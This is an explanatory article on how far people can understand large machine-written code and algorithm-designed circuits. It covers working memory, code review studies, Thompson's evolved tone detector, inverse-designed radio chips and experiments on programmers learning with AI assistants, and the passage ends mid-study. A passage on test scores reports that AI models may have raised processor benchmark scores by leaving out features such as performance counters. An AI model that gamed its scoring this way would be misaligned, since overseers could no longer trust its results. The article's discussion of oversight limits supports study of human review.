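# Human understanding of machine-generated software and designs, and what its limits mean for oversight

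## How people understand programs, and the limits of working memory

Program comprehension is building a mental model of what a program does and why. Engineers depend on it whenever they repair a program, extend it or approve someone else's change to it. It matters more now because coding agents, which are AI models that use tools to write, run and edit code over many steps, produce software faster than people can read it. Other algorithms design circuits that their own engineers cannot explain. In response, many companies and some laws require a person to look at the result before it goes into use. The value of that check depends on how much of a large system a person can understand in the time available, which psychologists and software researchers were studying long before machines wrote much code.

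Strictly, keeping a whole system in mind would mean knowing what every line does, why it is there, and what else any proposed change would disturb, without looking anything up. A person can come close to this with thirty lines, but nobody can do it with 200,000. People read slowly and can consider only a few things at once, while the number of ways the parts of a program can affect one another grows much faster than the number of parts.

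### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds while thinking. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of the field, reports that an item fades after about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps repeating it. The best-known estimate of the store's size comes from the psychologist George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. He reported that people could repeat about nine binary digits, seven or eight decimal digits, or about five one-syllable English words after hearing them once.

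These lists carry very different amounts of information. A binary digit carries one bit and a word picked from a list of a thousand carries about ten, so nine binary digits hold nine bits and five words hold about 50. The number of items varies far less. Miller called these items chunks, meaning groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit in memory. His example is a person learning telegraph code, who at first hears every dot and dash separately, then letters, and later words. The learner still holds only a few chunks, but each one carries more of the message.

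Chunking takes practice. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith taught volunteers to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. After five or ten minutes they could remember longer strings, though the gain was less than the arithmetic implied. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise people miss part of the next group while they are still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until he was fluent, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

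Miller himself suspected that the recurrence of seven in different experiments was a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued for a limit of about four chunks, with a range of three to five. He thought people scored higher when they quietly grouped or rehearsed the items, so he looked for experiments that prevented this, for instance by showing too much at once or by making people repeat a word continuously while the list was presented. He illustrated chunking with the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which a reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can remember as four chunks instead of twelve letters.

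Psychologists still disagree about the limit of working memory, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes both its definition and its measurement as matters of debate. Cowan lists seven positions opposed to his own, including that elapsed time sets the limit, that different materials have separate limits, and that no general figure exists. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not rehearse silently. For software, it hardly matters whether the limit is three or seven, since either number is tiny compared with the thousands of parts in a system.

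The limit on working memory applies only to what a person holds in mind at one moment. A programmer at a screen can scroll back, search and take notes, and long-term memory has no comparable ceiling, so someone who spends years with a program can come to know a great deal about it. Working memory restricts how much they can compare at once. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) gives some reason to think that people lose track of how items are related before they forget the items themselves. In two experiments, people made more errors as the lists of words they had to remember grew longer, mostly by giving a word from the same list in place of the right one. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which belonged where. A programmer comparing two distant pieces of code may similarly be sure of the names but unsure of their order, though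 Oberauer tested words, not code.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Much of a programmer's expertise consists of chunks. These three lines add up a list of prices:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

A beginner has to follow the steps: the total starts at zero, the loop visits each price, and each visit increases the total. An experienced programmer recognises the code as a sum. Letovsky and Soloway (1986) used nearly the same example, a running-total loop, in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*. They called such patterns plans, meaning known techniques for reaching a goal. A reader who recognises the plan can forget the individual lines and remember the goal.

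Here are three more lines, no longer than the others:

```
x ^= x << 13;
x ^= x >> 7;
x ^= x << 17;
```

Each line shifts the binary digits of x to the left or right and combines the result with the original. Most programmers can work out what each line does. Fewer can tell what the lines do together, and until they can, they have to remember every step separately, along with the numbers 13, 7 and 17, any of which might be a mistake. Someone who has worked on random-number generators recognises the lines as a common one, the xorshift generator, and remembers them as one chunk.

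Programmers also fail to recognize a plan when its lines are far apart in the code. Letovsky and Soloway filmed six professional programmers adding a feature to a Fortran program of about 300 lines that managed a small personnel database. The feature was to let a user restore a deleted record. Some of the programmers remarked that the documentation was better than average, but only three finished in the 90 minutes allowed.

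One line in the routine for deleting a record set a variable named IREC to zero. According to the documentation, IREC held the position of the current record, or zero if no such record existed. The line was actually there because of a different routine, the search routine, which saved time by reusing the old position if the user wanted the same record as before. Setting IREC to zero switched off that shortcut after a deletion. Four of the six programmers reacted visibly when they reached the line. One was so confused that he traced the variable through the program until he found out what it did. Another, with more experience, decided at once that the line was there because a deleted record has no position. His explanation agreed with the documentation but was wrong, so his version of the program searched the database needlessly whenever a user restored a record straight after deleting it.

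Another programmer copied a line that counted changes to the database, because he assumed restoring a record was a change. The program used the count only to decide whether to save the file at the end, so the copied line made it save more often than necessary. He had looked up the variable first, but the documentation described only what it contained, not what the count was for. Both mistakes made the program only slightly less efficient, so they would have been hard to notice. A study of six people and 300 lines of code can show how such errors arise, but not how common they are.

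### How a reader builds a mental model

Researchers describe two ways of understanding a program. A reader working bottom-up groups lines into chunks, and chunks into larger chunks, until the program's purpose becomes clear. A reader working top-down uses knowledge of the field to guess what the program must contain (a payroll program has to calculate tax somewhere), then searches the code for signs of it, called beacons. In practice people switch between the two, dropping a guess when it fails and forming a new one when they see a familiar name. According to von Mayrhauser (1995), the resulting mental model contains chunks, plans and hypotheses, and it can be complete or incomplete.

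Letovsky returned to the subject in *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), using recordings of professional programmers trying to understand a program. The events he identified included the questions they asked and the facts they conjectured about the code. Conjecture saves time, because following every question to its end would take far too long, but it also led to the wrong explanation of IREC.

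According to Fix (1993), Letovsky also argued that programmers can usually grasp a program's overall goals from its names and documentation, and can understand what each line does, but that a mental model also needs explicit links showing which lines serve which goal. It seems to follow that someone who has read the summary of a change and checked a few of its lines can feel well informed while having hardly any of these links.

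Programmers partly choose how much of a program to read. Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, watched experienced programmers enhance a personnel database and distinguished a systematic strategy from an as-needed one. Systematic readers trace data through the program to understand its behaviour as a whole, while as-needed readers study what the task seems to require. Eye-tracking research gives some support to the systematic strategy. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises an experiment and its replication in which reviewers who spent longer on an initial scan of the entire code found the defect sooner, though such a scan is only practical when the code is short enough.

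### Interactions and modules

As a program grows, the number of pairs of parts that a systematic reader has to consider grows much faster. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each part can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Four parts have 6 pairs, ten have 45, and a thousand have 499,500, not counting interactions among three or more parts. In a real program, the parts in most of these pairs are unrelated, but the reader still has to find out which ones are related. A list of the parts is little help with that, as the case of IREC shows.

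Programmers deal with this by dividing a system into modules. Under the principle of information hiding, which David Parnas set out in 1972, each module hides a design decision that is likely to change. Other modules use it only through an interface, a short statement of what they may request and what they will get back. Suppose the thousand parts form 20 modules of 50. Each module then contains 1,225 pairs of parts, and the modules form 190 pairs among themselves, for a total of 24,690, about 5 per cent of the original number. Someone working inside one module has to consider its 1,225 internal pairs and 19 neighbouring interfaces.

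Even 1,225 is far more than anyone can hold in mind at once, but a module can contain smaller modules, and a well-named interface works as a ready-made chunk. A programmer who writes "sort this list" doesn't need to think about how the sorting happens.

Dividing a program into modules reduces what a reader must keep in mind only as long as the modules affect one another solely through their interfaces. IREC broke this condition on a small scale, because whoever wrote the delete routine had to know about a shortcut inside the search routine. The condition also fails when two modules can both alter the same data, or when one relies on how fast another runs. A new requirement can also affect several modules at once because the designers divided the program with something else in mind. The resulting errors are hard to catch, because each module looks correct when a person reads it alone.

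### What reviewers find, and how fast they read

In code review, someone other than the author of a change examines it before it is merged into the shared program. This is the most common human check on software. Bacchelli (2022) cites a 2019 survey in which about 70% of developers spent 2 to 8 hours a week on code review.

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested whether a reviewer's working memory affects what the reviewer finds. Fifty people completed the experiment, 46 of them professional developers. They used a web page that resembled ordinary review tools to review one small change and two large ones to the text editor jEdit, which none of them had worked on. The researchers had planted extra defects in the code. Afterwards, 45 of the participants took a memory test in which they solved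 simple sums while remembering letters shown between the sums.

Baum and colleagues classed 6 of the 22 defects as delocalized, meaning that a reader can find them only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The small change contained one. A function expected two numbers in the order "from" and "to", but a line in another file supplied them in reverse, and each piece of code looks fine on its own.

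Working memory was associated with finding these defects and apparently no others. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no association, the correlation between memory score and delocalized defects found was 0.24, which was statistically significant. For all defects together it was 0.05, and for the ordinary ones it was almost exactly zero. This is the pattern one would expect from the psychology, but the effect is modest. The time a reviewer spent was more strongly associated with finding delocalized defects, at 0.44. A good memory seemed necessary for finding many of them but did not guarantee it. The study cannot establish cause, because nobody can assign people a different working memory. Many participants also scored near the top of the memory test, which may have hidden part of the effect. Baum and colleagues find the result somewhat encouraging, because it means that reviewers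 of average ability can still do valuable work.

The size of the change made a larger difference. The table lists the three changes and the reading rate for each, which is the number of lines shown divided by the mean review time.

| Change | Lines shown | Mean review time | Lines per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | about 220 | 59% |
| Large A, with much moved code | 490 | 23.9 minutes | about 1,230 | 35% |
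| Large B, with more complex logic | 233 | 26.9 minutes | about 520 | 35% |

Some of this gap could come from the particular defects in each change, so the researchers also compared defects of the same type. Large change A contained two errors like the reversed "from" and "to" in the small change. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 caught the reversal in the small change. Of the 25 who reviewed change A as their first large change, 9 caught one of its reversals and 8 caught the other. Hardly anyone who missed the error in the small change found one in the large change.

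The data do not confirm that overloaded memory explains why reviewers did worse on the large change, though it is the obvious explanation. If it were the cause, people with lower memory scores should have lost more ground, and Baum and colleagues found no significant sign of that. The reviewers may instead have read faster or lost interest. Their effort clearly declined, from an average of 30 minutes on the first large review to 21 on the second, and another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews. The cause may matter less to anyone who relies on review as a safeguard, since the defects got through either way.

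These rates come from volunteers who did not know the code and were looking for an unusual number of planted errors. People who know a system might go faster, or might take longer because they see more to worry about. Still, the rates give a rough sense of scale. The May 2026 rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was a million lines long. At 520 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,900 hours to read it, which is more than four years at 8 hours a week, the upper end of the range in the survey. At the faster rate of 1,230 lines an hour, it would still take about two years. If the detection rate for large changes held throughout, the reader would miss nearly two thirds of the defects.

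Some aids help reviewers somewhat, though none comes near to closing a gap of years. One is experience. Crk and colleagues (2016, cited by Baum and colleagues) recorded electrical activity in programmers' brains as they read code and found a lower mental load in the more experienced ones. The order in which files are presented may also help. According to Bacchelli, in more than half of reviews, reviewers began with whichever file the tool put first. Baum and colleagues compared sensible orders with poor ones and saw a tendency in favour of the sensible ones, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports a later study from the University of Zurich in which checklists made the search for errors more efficient.

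### What the authors of a program know

The people who wrote a program know it differently from people who have only read it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the programmers' knowledge is the main product of programming and the program text is a by-product. He called this knowledge the theory of the program, taking the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

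Naur argued that programmers who have the theory of a program can do more than its documents allow. They can explain how each part of the program text corresponds to something in the world, and why each part is as it is. Most importantly, they can respond sensibly to a request for a change, which requires seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can write down the criteria for recognising a face or a tune. If he is right, no document can contain everything these programmers know about the program.

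His main evidence is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that were already part of the compiler's structure and were discussed at length in the documentation. The proposals relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. When the first group reviewed the plans, it saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without access to the first group. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions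 had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised a new team to consider discarding the program text and solving the problem afresh.

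That is a strong claim to rest on a few cases from his own experience and that of acquaintances. In the compiler case, the second group succeeded with both documents and advice, so the case cannot show how far good documents alone would have taken them. Naur also softens the claim by allowing that a new team might revive a program at great cost, though he warns that the revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the text. In this weaker form the argument is hard to dispute. A reader can arrive at a coherent explanation of the code, as the experienced programmer did with IREC, and be unable to tell from that part of the code that the author had a different reason. The argument from faces and tunes is weaker now, because machines have learned to recognise both from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. Naur may still be right that written rules cannot express a theory,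 but it no longer follows that only a person could have one. Barn and Clark, who re-appraised the essay for modern software engineering, side with Naur against what they see as a preoccupation with methods and notations.

Another of Naur's cases is closer to how large systems survive. A company sold a system for monitoring industrial production, and each installation had a program of around 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked with it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation and guidance, but they regularly got into difficulties that the company's own programmers could easily clear up.

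Given the limits of memory, no member of the group could have held 200,000 lines in mind, and nothing in this account requires it. They each understood parts of the system, and other people could ask them about those parts. Ordinary code review relies on the same arrangement. A reviewer who finds a puzzling line can ask the author why it is there, then check the answer against the code.

Teams often lose their understanding of programs that people wrote, because people leave and forget. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term cognitive debt for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. But someone once had a reason for each part of such a program, and the team may still be able to ask them. When a coding agent writes the program, or an algorithm evolves a circuit, there may never have been such a person. An engineer can ask the agent for an explanation and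 will usually get one, but has to judge whether it is true from the code and its tests, without a colleague who remembers why the code was written that way.

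## Circuits and chips designed by algorithms that their engineers could not explain

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer design an electronic circuit by trial and error, with no engineer choosing the connections. The circuit worked, but Thompson could not explain how. Its size cannot have been the obstacle, because it had only 32 working parts, about as many as the lines in a program that one person can keep in mind.

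### Thompson's tone detector

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can change at any time by loading a new string of bits into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell is linked to its four neighbours and can compute a simple logical function of the signals it receives, such as whether two of them are both on. It can also pass a signal straight across. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described a complete circuit.

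The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and zero for the other. Thompson allowed no clock or external timing component, either of which would have made the task trivial, and many people thought it could not be done without them. A cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond, so the circuit had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer than the delay of any of its parts.

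Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst.
3. It scored the circuit by how much the readings for the two tones differed.
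4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents chosen by rank, so that the best circuit could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. Offspring often combined the strings of two parents, and on average 2.7 of their bits changed at random.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 with the new generation.

Apart from a constant factor, the score was |k₁A − k₂B|, where A is the sum of the five readings for the low tone and B the sum for the high tone. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave such circuits a few points, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring rule, based only on whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for "on", failed.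 Thompson's explanation is that this kind of search needs to reward very small improvements.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whichever tone it received. By generation 650 the outputs for the two tones had begun to differ, and by generation 3,500 they looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, so the 250,000 tests alone took about two weeks.

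### What the analysis explained

Thompson first removed everything that had no path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. Then a program held the cells at constant values one at a time, in random order, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit worse.

Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding most of these at a constant value did little damage, but doing this to one of them had a severe effect, even though its result was not routed anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, effects that designers of digital circuits normally try to make irrelevant.

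Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a longer analysis in 1999. Each tone is a signal that switches between high and low, and each high stretch lasts 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. They found that the output settled on the right answer within 0.2 microseconds of the end of a single high stretch. The circuit therefore had to register how long the stretch had lasted, yet they could find no activity during it. The cells settled into fixed states almost as soon as the input went high, and power consumption fell to its resting level. Thompson and Layzell also routed internal signals to a pin and built a detector for very brief pulses, but neither test showed any activity.

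They could explain what happened next. When the input dropped, one group of cells began to oscillate, and the first tenth of a microsecond of the oscillation depended on how long the input had been high. The other cells turned that difference into a steady output. This step relied on exact delays along a few connections. The grey cells all lay on or beside them, so interfering with those cells probably changed the delays. Varying the delays in a simulation had a similar effect.

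Thompson and Layzell never found what stored the length of the stretch. They ruled out several candidates, including heat produced by the circuit itself, and guessed that charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere the chip's makers had not intended. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy made from separate small chips told the tones apart.

Even so, the partial explanation helped in judging whether the circuit would keep working. A circuit with feedback loops can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and brief tests would miss this. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a failure was highly unlikely because every high stretch reset the cells to the same state.

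### Radio chips designed backwards

In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology published a paper in *Nature Communications* on a method for designing wireless chips. These chips combine transistors with shaped pieces of metal that guide, split and filter radio waves. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the Princeton group, designers usually start with a known arrangement of parts and adjust its dimensions, through slow trial and error or from experience, until it works as required.

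Inverse design starts from the required behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) applies a version of this method to one type of amplifier. The designers divide the metal area into small squares, or pixels, each of which either contains metal or doesn't. They train a neural network to predict, for a given pattern, how much of a signal entering at each connection comes out at the others at each frequency. A genetic algorithm generates patterns and the network scores them, because a full electromagnetic simulation of every candidate would be far too slow. The Princeton group likewise combined a neural network with an evolutionary search.

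Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), a reprint of Princeton's press release, reports that the method produces in minutes structures that could take conventional algorithms weeks. It credits the circuits with "previously unachievable performance" but gives no measurements. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a later paper on automated radio design, gives a measurement for one of the group's amplifiers, whose maximum output power stays within a factor of two of its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Electronics For You makes a more modest claim, that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them.

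Sengupta said of the structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also said that the AI produces both efficient and faulty arrangements, sometimes with elements that don't work, and that human designers still have to correct the faulty ones. Presumably, designers who don't understand a layout notice its faults by simulating or measuring it, because they can't tell much from the layout itself.

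*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California, describes a method by the doctoral student Vinay Chenna and his professor, Hossein Hashemi. Earlier work, including Princeton's, shaped a single layer of metal, while Chenna's algorithm shapes up to seven. It starts with a familiar shape, such as a spiral, flips a pixel at random, runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if performance improves. It uses no neural network, because Chenna estimates that generating the training data would take decades. A commercial foundry has made the chips, and the power amplifiers reached an efficiency of over 30 per cent. Chenna said that he and Hashemi cannot explain why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said he could not explain why they were better than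 his own.

### Size and unfamiliar structure

The number of possible designs for a chip has little bearing on how hard the chosen one is to understand, though accounts of these chips often stress it. Sengupta said that an advanced wireless chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, and that no person could understand such complexity. Gruet puts the number of possible layouts for one of Chenna's components at 10³²⁴. Nobody could try that many designs, but if each pixel can only be metal or empty, 10³²⁴ layouts correspond to about 1,080 pixels, which would fit in a 33 × 33 grid. A 17 × 17 grid already allows more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a person can take in a picture of that size at a glance.

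Such a picture lacks parts that an engineer recognises. In a conventional radio chip, an engineer can identify a metal spiral as an inductor, knows what it does by itself, and can predict roughly what a larger one would do. In a pixel layout, each patch of metal may have no function of its own. Thompson made the same point about his circuit. Human designers divide a circuit into modules, much as programmers divide a program, but nothing in his search favoured modular designs.

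Thompson's circuit was also harder to explain than the radio chips. The radio designers can use simulators to predict how a pattern of metal will behave, even when they cannot explain the result in terms of parts. Thompson and Layzell also simulated their circuit, but the simulation did not predict that it would work.

Large digital chips usually pose the opposite problem, because engineers can read each part but nobody can hold the whole chip in mind. OpenAI reports that its models rewrote pieces of Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, and reduced the area of two of its main units by about 13 and 10 per cent. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 per cent less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. In similar work for the chipmaker AMD, the models made their changes in SystemVerilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits, and standard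 tools checked that each rewritten block behaved as before. An engineer who doubts a change can therefore read the block.

A method from MIT stays even closer to familiar designs. Infobae's *Científicos del MIT desarrollan un modelo de IA que puede diseñar chips* (2026) describes SLIC, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. SLIC proposes values for the components of an analog circuit, simulates the result and adjusts the values, much as an engineer would. An engineer can still see what each component is for, though its value may be surprising.

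An unconventional design can still have parts that people can learn. The startup Architect Labs claims that its AI agents designed an entire processor, Frostbite. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* explains that Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which are graphs that compute by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. Few engineers think this way, but interaction nets date from 1990 and have rules that a person can study. So far Frostbite exists only in simulation.

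Machine design can also remove some of the boundaries that make a large chip manageable. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Ricursive Intelligence optimises a whole chip at once, where engineers would divide it into dozens of blocks. Its founders had earlier helped to develop Google's AlphaChip, which produced a doughnut-shaped arrangement that surprised engineers but worked better. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that AlphaChip mostly places the blocks and does not invent the architecture. People can therefore still read the logic of a chip whose layout looks strange. If an algorithm also removed the boundaries in the logic, engineers would have to understand a design too large to hold in mind and too entangled to study piece by piece.

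Engineers may also be able to choose how conventional a design looks. *K-TRAIL* cites a 2026 paper by Sengupta's group on low-noise amplifiers, whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". Designers with that choice could find out how much performance they would lose by using a more familiar circuit.

### When measuring a component is enough

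Many engineers would reply that nobody needs to understand a component if it performs well in tests. Black-box testing, which checks a component's inputs and outputs without considering what is inside, works very well for some of these parts. A piece of shaped metal has no memory, and at normal signal strengths its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each. Measuring it at every relevant frequency therefore shows how it will respond to practically any signal in that range.

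The same reasoning applies to parts that handle light. Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* reports on three inverse-designed components from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, including a mirror 11 micrometres long that reflects up to 98.5 per cent of incoming light. Each has one narrow job that researchers can measure directly. The researchers have not yet combined the three in a working circuit, where reflections from one part could affect another. An amplifier needs more tests than a mirror, since its response also depends on signal strength and supply voltage, but there are still few conditions to vary.

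Testing every possible input soon becomes impractical for digital components. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Engineers have to use something they know about the adder's structure, or compare it with a design they already trust. Large programs are even harder to test exhaustively, which limits what their test suites can establish.

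Black-box testing also requires testers to know the conditions in which the part will operate. Thompson's circuit became less reliable outside the temperature range of the search, during which the chip stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. Thompson later warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43 °C the output for the high tone occasionally dropped to zero, and at 23.5 °C the output for the low tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its only measure of time was the electrical behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature.

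The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range to which the search had exposed it, and made occasional errors outside that range. Retellings often exaggerate this sensitivity to temperature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, states that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.

The circuit also depended on the individual piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the score of the circuit that had been best fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit did worse on a second chip of the same model.

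Modern chips vary too. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. The clock in a digital design keeps such differences from affecting the result, as long as they stay within limits, but a circuit without a clock lacks this protection.

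Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that could cope with all these conditions would score well. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which conditions to vary. Any electronics engineer would know to vary temperature and voltage, but a circuit that works by an unexplained mechanism may depend on other conditions that nobody thinks to test. An explanation is useful partly because it helps testers identify those conditions.

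The score can also leave out something the designer wanted. Whitley and colleagues evolved a second kind of circuit to produce pulses at a set frequency, and scored each circuit by counting its pulses for one second. The best one got the maximum score, but on an oscilloscope its output was a high voltage with irregular dips, and the frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 hertz. OpenAI had a related problem when it asked its models to produce fast processors. All five models scored higher when they worked from written requirements than when they improved an existing design. OpenAI suggests that part of the advantage may have come from leaving out features of the existing designs, such as performance counters, that did little for speed on the test programs.

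One precaution is to keep some tests out of the design process. Architect Labs tuned Frostbite on 10 programs and reserved 15 for the final evaluation. In simulation, Frostbite did 6.02 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core on the tuning programs, but only 3.83 times as much on the reserved ones. On one reserved program, it did only 1.15 times as much.

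## What programmers understand of code a model wrote for them

A chip designer can measure a component they cannot explain and then leave it unchanged, but programmers usually repair and extend a program for years. Someone has to understand the program well enough to judge whether a change is safe. People used to gain much of this understanding while writing the program. Two randomised experiments published in 2026 tested how much they still gain when a model writes it.

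### Learning a library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two small tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program runs several jobs at once by switching between them while some are waiting. The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. The second was to write a routine that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone received a short explanation of the concepts and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

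After spending up to 35 minutes on the tasks, the participants took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code did, and explain Trio's main ideas. Those who had used the assistant did worse.

The paper and a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supported the research, both put the gap at 17%. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, so the 17 is a difference in percentage points, and the AI group scored about a quarter lower than the other group. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A chart in Anthropic's summary fits the smaller figure, since it shows the group without AI at about 65%. Either way, the effect is fairly large for such a short exercise. It is about 0.74 standard deviations, and a gap of that size would appear by chance only about once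 in a hundred such experiments.

The assistant did not clearly save time. People who had it took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. These results do not support the claim that AI makes programmers slower, although Goedecke writes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people treated the paper as proof that it makes them slower and dumber.

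The finding on speed also depends on how Shen and Tamkin set up the tasks. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, and recordings showed the group without AI struggling with ordinary Python syntax. The researchers wanted to measure how well people learned Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main study, which probably removed part of the assistant's advantage. Earlier pilots had failed because about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

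Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding. Participants without the AI assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the effect does not seem confined to beginners.

Scores within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 participants by how they had used the assistant.

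| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
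| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no assistant, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked questions may have been more curious or better prepared, so the table doesn't show that asking for explanations would help everyone. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

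Errors may explain part of the gap. The typical participant without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, and fixing one of those without help required learning the idea that the quiz later tested. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive, but finding errors is most of the work of reviewing machine-written code.

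### Knowing one's own program

A person could fail a quiz on Trio and still know their own program well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well students knew their own programs. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

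Half of the students worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly and summarised its changes, which they could accept, reject or alter. The rest used a chatbot that could not see their files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students had 50 minutes and did not know a test would follow.

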